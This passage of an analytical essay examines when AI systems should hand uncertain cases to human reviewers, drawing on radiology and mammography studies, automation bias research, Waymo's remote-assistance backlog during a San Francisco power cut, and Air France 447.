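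Requiring a person's approval also creates a pause, and it is easy to credit the person with the pause's benefits. A hospital might hold an order for an hour until a doctor signs it, and a blood result that arrives in that hour might show that the order was wrong. An automatic one-hour hold followed by a second check of the record could have caught the same error. If no new information arrives and the doctor has none that the machine lacks, the hold only delays the order by an hour. The doctor adds value beyond the pause by bringing information or judgment that would otherwise be missing.

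Many systems can build in a pause without adding a reviewer. An AI agent that tidies a company's files could move old folders to a holding area for a month instead of deleting them. Anyone who needed a folder could restore it, and nobody would have to approve thousands of deletions in advance. Stanislav Petrov also kept an option open in 1983 when he didn't report an attack. He could still have reported one a few minutes later, but nobody could have called back a retaliatory strike. A rule requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm any alarm before it counted could have gained the same few minutes.

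Arrow and Fisher's argument favours options that people can still change later, and doing nothing isn't always one of them. A patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung may die while waiting for a scan. Starting a blood thinner immediately and stopping it if the scan is clear may keep more options open than waiting, although the drug may cause a serious bleed, which can't be undone either.

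## What people do with cases the machine is unsure of

The hospital examples so far have given each doctor a fixed error rate. In practice, a doctor who takes over a case usually sees the machine's answer, which can change the doctor's judgment for better or worse. A doctor who would have been more accurate than the machine without seeing its answer may do no better than the machine after seeing it.

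*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, each of which measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together did a task. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. A trial that compares doctors with and without AI help can therefore show a clear benefit even if the AI would have made fewer errors by itself.

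The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI did better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. They cite experiments that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Choosing at random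 between a person's answers and a machine's could never beat both, so the people classifying birds must have had some idea of which answers to keep.

Neither telling people how confident the AI was nor explaining its answers made a significant difference. A hospital therefore can't assume that labelling a case "uncertain" will lead its doctors to handle it well.

The AI systems in these experiments are several years old. Newer systems will outperform people at more tasks, and in these experiments adding a person made results worse on tasks where the AI was better. But the experiments compared people and AI on whole tasks. A system that is better overall may still be worse than people on the cases it is unsure of, and a hospital that defers only those cases to people needs to know how those cases turn out.

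### Radiologists and uncertain predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI system's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI system, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and gave a probability for each condition based on the X-ray alone. The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

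The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve significantly on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use information that the AI lacked.

The average effect was roughly zero because the AI's predictions improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it gave the condition an intermediate probability. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced it for those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

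When the AI was unsure, radiologists working without it were more accurate than the AI, so premise 3, that a person would err less than the machine, was true of these cases. The radiologists lost part of this advantage when they saw the AI's prediction. The assumption that people judge uncertain cases better without the machine's prediction was therefore correct for these X-rays, though Sargeant and colleagues called it "frequently unwarranted".

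### How an uncertain prediction misleads

More information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how they did it with a formula that can be written in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the AI = L^b × (odds before)^d

L is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. For a perfect reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1, and L includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own opinion, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's reading were independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

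Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 20%, then the AI gives 40%. Because 40% is far above 10%, the prediction looks like strong evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio L of 6. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves from 20% to 32%. If the AI's prediction is based on new, independent evidence, the right answer is 60%, so the radiologist has moved too little. If it is based on the same shadow, the right answer is still 20%, and the radiologist has counted the shadow twice.

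Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because someone who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and ends up better off. Counting shared evidence twice can move a person in the wrong direction. This happened when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. On average, the radiologists raised their estimates when a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

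*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found automation neglect in another experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations. Its reanalysis of the radiologists' data found suggestive evidence of similar patterns.

### Splitting cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction should decide each case. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the answer depended on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it would prevent. If the cost is very high, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases and decide most of those without seeing the prediction. The researchers conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed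 to with AI".

If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, they would see the AI's predictions much more often. Even then, if a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would never change the AI's decision in those cases.

The specialists who set the correct answers had the clinical history and CheXpert did not, which made the standard harder for CheXpert to meet. A current system that could read the history might leave radiologists with fewer cases. The calculation also covers one condition at a time and assumes radiologists would behave the same way if they knew they were getting only the difficult cases. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the conclusion may not apply to generative AI, such as chatbots.

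Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. The combination outperformed the better of the two working alone by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative.

### Automation bias

The usual explanation for why people fail to correct machines is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, says this bias is a particular risk under time pressure or a high workload. AI tools are often meant to save effort, but a doctor saves effort only by checking the output less carefully.

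People can accept a machine's false alarm or overlook something because the machine did not flag it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes experiments showing that radiologists are susceptible to both errors. It also covers a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained to use AI. Explanations don't seem to protect people much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When its predictions came with explanations, their accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

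These results and the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight can both be true, because people vary, and someone can give a machine too little weight on average while still following it in the wrong cases. Following a machine does harm only if the person would have done better without it. In the example of 1,000 patients, the machine is unsure about 200 and errs on 60 of them, while the better doctor would err on 30. If that doctor accepted the machine's answer in a third of their disagreements, regardless of who was right, the doctor's errors would rise from 30 to 40. If the weaker doctor did the same, that doctor's errors would fall from 76 to about 71.

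Automation bias is therefore hard to diagnose from how often people agree with a machine. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI system to look for blood clots in the lung on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but it is too blunt a measure to show which explanation is right. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

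Doctors may also have a selfish reason to agree with the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who depart from an AI's advice are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who is only slightly more confident than the AI might then follow its advice for legal protection, even when the doctor's own view is more likely to be right.

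*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI is limited and doesn't establish how often harm occurs in routine care or how large it is. The review also describes benefits, such as more cancers found in breast screening.

### A machine that gradually fails

Human oversight is supposed to help most when a machine breaks down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants, described as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then set its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and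 none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them also classified each recording before seeing the AI's advice, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so harder recordings can't explain the decline. In the last block, anyone who realised what was happening could have got every answer right by choosing the opposite of the AI's advice. Yet only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed.

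In the first block, when the AI was performing well, the participants were less accurate than the AI. In the last three blocks, after the AI had got worse, they were more accurate than it was, so they were correcting some of its errors. But they were still less accurate than people working unaided. This fits what Crootof, Kaminski and Price call the "MABA-MABA trap", the mistake of expecting a combined system to have the strengths of both its parts.

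The experiment compressed a breakdown into 40 recordings, always in the same order. Because the last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, the experiment can't show which had more effect. Participants knew little about each patient beyond sex, age group and recording site on the chest, while a doctor with a patient in the room might notice more. On the other hand, participants had no time pressure or competing duties.

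The AI's only output was "normal" or "abnormal", with no indication of uncertainty. A hospital that called in doctors only for uncertain cases would need some other sign that the system was failing. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that systems display their uncertainty, and that hospitals and developers monitor performance across many patients instead of relying on each doctor to notice a decline.

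### Forming a view before seeing the machine's

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. People can anchor on the first answer they see and then look mainly for evidence that supports it. A doctor who has already examined the evidence and committed to a diagnosis should be better able to treat the machine's answer as a second opinion. Schlicker and colleagues cite a finding by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI.

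Their own experiment did not support the remedy. The group that answered before seeing the AI's advice did no better overall, and in the last block its final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. Participants who answered first gave better answers unaided than after seeing the advice, and they changed some right answers to wrong ones.

The reason may be that the participants took the AI's disagreement as a sign that they were wrong, perhaps because they had heard that it was 96% accurate. As the AI got worse, their ratings of confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their ratings of trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues call this explanation tentative.

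In a study of visual puzzles in Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 participants answered each puzzle and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it about 82% of the time if their confidence was 1 and 36% of the time if it was 5. Writing down an answer first may therefore do little to keep people from switching when they doubt that answer, and doctors are often unsure about the same cases that are difficult for the machine.

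The radiology experiment also gives some evidence against the remedy. The researchers had readings of the same patients with and without AI from 68 of the radiologists, 35 of whom always made the unaided reading first. Across the whole group, the AI's predictions still did harm where the radiologist had been confident that a condition was absent.

Even if recording a first answer doesn't improve the final one, it gives the hospital a continuing record of how accurate its doctors are without the machine, which it needs to apply the comparative rule. It also shows whether doctors are changing right answers to wrong ones after seeing the machine's. The extra step takes time, but it may help doctors keep skills they would lose if they always began with the machine's answer.

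### Saying "I don't know"

A doctor who receives an uncertain case can admit ignorance instead of guessing, then order a scan, question the patient or consult a specialist. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI advice affects whether people admit ignorance in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked everyone the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and always let participants decline to answer.

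The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong. In experiments 1a to 3, participants could choose whether to see its answer. In experiment 4, the answer appeared automatically. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Questions declined without AI | Questions declined with AI |
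|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI answered 9.2%. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right alone. The AI group's average confidence was also higher, at 76 out of 100 compared with 30.

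Having money at stake made people more careful. They asked for advice less often, and their accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, but people with AI still declined far fewer questions than people without it. At the rates stated in Experiment 3, the average participant with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average participant without AI and nothing for someone who declined every question.

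These experiments show what happens when advice is almost always wrong. A person who follows a usually reliable adviser has good reason to say "I don't know" less often. Stronger models also answered most of the film questions correctly much of the time. But when a hospital refers cases because the machine is unsure, it selects those where the machine's advice is less reliable than usual. If the machine's best guess still appears on the doctor's screen, it could discourage the doctor from ordering a test. A clear warning that the machine was unsure might reduce this effect, but the experiments did not test such a warning.

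### Probabilities, explanations and routing

Cohen and colleagues compared several ways of helping people decide when to trust an AI. In the main puzzle study, they divided 100 students into five groups. One group worked alone, one saw only the AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with either an explanation in words, a map of the parts of the image that mattered most, or the probability the AI gave to each option. They chose difficult puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People working alone were right 24.6% of the time, and the groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw probabilities did best, but the differences among the four AI-assisted groups could have been due to chance.

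The researchers then calculated how accurate the answers would be if the system kept the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart and used the person's answer otherwise. This *routing* raised accuracy to 69.5%, the highest figure for the puzzles. In another study in the same paper, 80 students answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

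| Task | Method | AI's right answers kept | AI's wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Person sees probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles | Routing by probability | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |
| Logic | Person sees probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic | Person sees the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Routing only the uncertain puzzles to people corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than having people decide every puzzle. Its whole advantage came from stopping people from overruling right answers. This is a good reason to keep people away from the cases a machine is confident about, whether or not they are especially good at the others.

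However, nobody worked under the routing rule. Cohen and colleagues applied it afterwards to the answers of the 20 people who had seen the AI's predictions and their probabilities. People who knew they would get only the doubtful puzzles might have tried harder or trusted the AI less. People working alone did so badly that sending them the doubtful puzzles without the AI's prediction would probably have lowered the score. Radiologists were close to their AI in ability and had the opposite problem, so whether to hide the prediction depends partly on how good people are without it.

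On the logic questions, only the AI's explanations raised people's accuracy above the AI's own 60%. With explanations written by human experts, people were 55.5% accurate. Probabilities helped little because the AI often gave very high ones to wrong answers, which would also make routing less effective. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal arguments better than visual patterns, but the two studies also used different AI models, which may account for some of the difference.

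### Whether learning can recover the losses

Defenders of human involvement can reply that most experiments give people little chance to learn how to use the machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) makes this case by reanalysing the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. In a typical study, participants made 30 decisions in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included groups that got such feedback.

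| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | +0.12 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 |

The pattern makes sense because an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but someone who later finds out which answers were right can learn which explanations to distrust. Berger and colleagues also had data on individual decisions from three studies, in which participants learned to follow a better-performing AI over time only when the task gave them useful signals.

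The evidence is still weak. For both feedback results in the table, the range of plausible values includes zero, and the figure for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 comparisons. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The reanalysis therefore gives a good reason to run such experiments, but doesn't show that training would turn an average loss into a gain.

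In the radiology experiment, the AI scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates scored 0.88. The ideal combination would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. Radiologists would miss most of that improvement if they kept counting the same evidence twice. A hospital could instead collect each radiologist's estimate before showing the AI's, then combine the two with a formula. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people might then exaggerate their estimates to influence the result.

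People also learn most slowly from feedback on the cases a machine is most likely to defer to them. A doctor who correctly judges that a clot is 60% likely, and treats it, will still be wrong four times in ten. By the usual statistical standards, the doctor would need the outcomes of about 180 cases to tell whether their decisions were right 70% of the time or 60%, compared with about 60 cases to tell 98% from 88%. Doctors could get feedback sooner by practising on old cases with known outcomes, as long as those cases resemble the ones the machine now passes to them.

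## How many uncertain cases people can take, and how fast

Even a doctor who handles uncertain cases well can handle only a limited number. If a review takes six minutes, the 200 uncertain cases in the earlier example need 20 hours of a doctor's time. The rule for handing over a case includes a fixed penalty for that time, but a case may also have to wait for a doctor, and the wait depends on what else has arrived.

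Waits become long well before the doctor runs out of time. Suppose one doctor reviews ten cases an hour on average, and requests come in at random moments. The standard formula for such a queue is

average wait = u/(1 − u) × average length of a review

where *u* is the share of the doctor's time that reviews take up. The average wait is 6 minutes when *u* is 50%, 54 minutes when it is 90%, and almost two hours when it is 95%. A hospital that wants quick answers therefore has to pay for some idle time.

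*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses a queue of this type to calculate the minimum staffing. The machine must pass on fewer cases each hour than all the reviewers together can complete. A system that sees 100 patients an hour and passes on a fifth of them creates 20 reviews an hour. Two such doctors would never catch up, so the hospital needs at least three.

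### A steady flow of mammograms

Breast screening in Sweden is a good example of successfully rationing experts' attention. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, which is expensive where radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms need the second reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Lancet, January 2026).

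The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, the AI system scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

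| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings, for about 40,000 women in each group | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial's aim was only to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. The improvement in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031). The last row amounts to a 44% fall in workload. It comes from *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 or so women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues.

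That analysis also shows that the radiologists found far more cancers per hour of reading when scores were higher. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, they found six cancers, or one for about every 5,000 readings. At 50 readings an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, each of those cancers took about 100 hours to find. At scores of 8 and 9, each cancer took about four hours. At a score of 10, screening found cancer in one woman in 14, so each cancer took about half an hour, even with two readers.

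However, MASAI is indirect evidence for the argument from uncertainty, because the AI sorted mammograms by risk rather than by the uncertainty of its predictions. If the AI rated cancer as almost certain, two radiologists read the mammogram, whereas a rule based on uncertainty would have left it to the AI. The two ways of sorting overlap when a disease is rare, because most scans are then very likely to be normal and a higher risk brings the probability of disease closer to 50%. Even among the 490 women the AI placed at the very highest risk, screening found cancer in only 28%.

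A radiologist also read every mammogram, so the AI never decided a case alone. Readers saw the AI's score for every mammogram and its marks on suspicious areas for scores of 8 to 10. They had instructions to call back the women in the top 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. Lång and colleagues expected that readers who knew the risk would look harder at the high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on the others. The trial therefore tested sorting and showing readers the AI's output together, and can't isolate the effect of sorting. Removing the second reader for most women seems unlikely to have raised sensitivity by itself, so the scores and marks probably explain much of the increase. A third group, in which the AI chose the number of readers but hid its output from them, would have separated the two effects.

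The conditions were also favourable. Women come by appointment, so the number of scans changes little from day to day, and nobody needs an answer within minutes. Twelve of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 cases a year. The 306 women whose mammograms the AI failed to score got the standard reading.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that the assistant sends the car advice but doesn't take control of it.

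According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to California's regulator that the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

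The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Some were unrelated to dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. But SFCTA, the city's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo's cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. City staff trying to report the problem also had to wait. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

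Waymo blames the number of requests, though outside experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

### Why uncertainty arrives in clusters

A remote assistant can deal with one dark traffic signal in moments, but the power cut made hundreds of cars uncertain for the same reason on the same evening. Any system that defers to people when it is uncertain is likely to have this problem, because the uncertainty often comes from a change in the world, and a change usually affects many cases. A new virus could make the hospital's system uncertain about half of its patients in the week when its doctors are busiest.

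A small calculation shows how quickly this gets out of hand. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which designs a review system for AI-written submissions, uses this formula for the backlog:

next backlog = old backlog + new work − capacity (or zero, if that is negative)

Suppose a fleet of cars normally sends 10 requests a minute, and its staff can answer 15. A power cut raises requests to 25 a minute for one hour.

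| Minutes since the power cut began | Requests waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 15 | 150 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 20 minutes |
| 60 (power returns) | 600 | 40 minutes |
| 120 | 300 | 20 minutes |
| 180 | 0 | None |

One hour of overload causes three hours of delays. Yet the average over the whole day is only 10.6 requests a minute, or 71% of what the staff can handle, so a manager who looked at daily averages would think the fleet had people to spare. (A real car that is stuck sends no new requests, which would slow the growth, but it may also block other cars that then need help.)

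Each request also delays every request behind it. Together, the staff handle one request every four seconds. If a car sends a needless request just as the power cut begins, all 2,700 requests that arrive before the backlog clears will wait four seconds longer, a total of three hours of added waiting.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) concludes that the harm done by handing over a case depends on the state of the queue. Suppose a machine errs on 30% of its doubtful cases, a person errs on 15% of them, and each minute of waiting does a hundredth as much harm as an error. Handing over then stops being worthwhile when the wait reaches 15 minutes, about 23 minutes into the power cut. After that, the machine should itself decide the kind of cases it was right to hand over half an hour earlier, although it is no surer of them. Greater uncertainty in the system as a whole has weakened the argument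 for asking a person.

Managing the queue badly can add to the delay. The legal scholar Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this happened in San Francisco, where some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A can't move until car B does, answering A's request first achieves nothing. Smith also objects to how the cars waited, because he thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, has not reached a safe state. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes other incidents in which a driverless car stopped and emergency crews had to get help for it or disable it. Stopping was an understandable default, since a car that waits ten seconds at a junction does little harm, but it became unsafe when many cars stopped at once for minutes at a time.

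### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests from its cars. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Hundreds of cars had been sending much the same request, so it makes sense for a person to answer once for all of them. Waymo also says it has set up a system for prioritizing problems and given its hotline staff more training. But SFCTA reports that the company would not say how many cars it has per remote assistant, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

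A shared answer can cover why the signals are dark, but not what is happening at a particular junction. During the power cut, police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. That fault may have nothing to do with the changes after the power cut, but a car that asks fewer questions has to be better at noticing exceptions.

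### Air France 447

Unlike Waymo's cars, an airliner cannot stop. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when its airspeed readings stopped agreeing, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight control system, "reacting as designed" in the words of the Flight Safety Foundation, rejected the readings, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The system had correctly detected that its information was unreliable and handed control to the pilots.

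The captain was resting, so two copilots took over. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, describes what followed. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. After 46 seconds, a sustained stall warning began. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot mostly kept it up. Within the first minute, the aircraft was outside the limits of normal flight. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

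The crew noticed immediately that they had lost the speed readings, but neither copilot called for the procedure for this. Another alarm was sounding for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and the BEA thinks that the pilots may not have registered the stall warning, or may not have believed it. The pilot flying may have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. He may also have followed a display that was still showing a nose-up command, which was the wrong direction, after the automation had handed over control.

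The captain came back after about a minute and a half, but a second opinion from someone more senior did not help. He had not seen how the trouble started, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything, so he had far too little time to work out what was wrong.

Lack of practice made this worse. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. FlightGlobal quotes the BEA's view that shock at the disconnection explains the pilot's excessive movements, and that the lack of training amplified the problem. The BEA adds that a pilot is unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in a career.

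One accident can't show how often such handovers fail. The BEA also studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings while cruising, and the crews of those flights survived. Crews can therefore cope with such a handover. On flight 447, the autopilot had good reason to hand over control, but the crew were not ready to take it.

### The ironies of automation

Twenty-six years before the accident, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are often unready to take over. She was writing mainly about factories and power stations, where a computer ran the process and an operator stepped in when something went wrong. Designers automated the parts they knew how to automate, often because they thought people unreliable, and left the operator with the rest, which was the hardest part of the job.

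The operator then gets less practice, and skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may no longer be good at the task. But operators usually have to take over when something is wrong, which requires unusual actions and therefore more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

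Her other point is that an operator who runs a process continuously has a picture of its current state and where it is heading, and that this picture takes time to build. In some plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once, as the captain of flight 447 did, can't do this and decides on very little information.

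Deferral by uncertainty has the same problem in a milder form. If the machine is unsure about 200 of every 1,000 cases and passes them to a doctor, the doctor still gets regular practice on the right kind of case. But as the machine improves, it may pass on only 20, and those are probably harder. The doctor could then become too out of practice to be worth consulting without anyone noticing, because there would be few cases to judge the doctor by. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training one.

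### Evidence that skills fade

AI may already be making skilled people worse at their work, but the evidence is less clear than the theory suggests. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After several clinics introduced AI assistance, the rate at which experienced doctors found adenomas without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study was observational, covered only 19 doctors, and compared patients from before and after the change who differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. It adds that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

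Experiments give more reason for concern, though mostly about people who are still learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a study of high-school students who did better in practice sessions with unrestricted AI access but then scored lower on exams without it.

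In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first with the option of asking AI for help and later without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. This could be because weaker solvers ask more often, but the researchers also estimated each person's underlying ability and found that improvement depended more on how much people kept reasoning independently than on how often they asked. The experiment was short and used a simulated assistant, so it is weak evidence of how five years of AI use would affect a doctor.

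*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the evidence on loss of skill "nascent" and defines what a good study would measure:

effect on skill = unaided performance after a period of using the algorithm − unaided performance if the person had never used it

Nobody can observe the second term for someone who has used the algorithm. A hospital could estimate it by introducing a system to randomly chosen doctors first and testing all the doctors without the system a year later. The colonoscopy study compared the same clinics before and after, so its result could reflect other things that changed in between.

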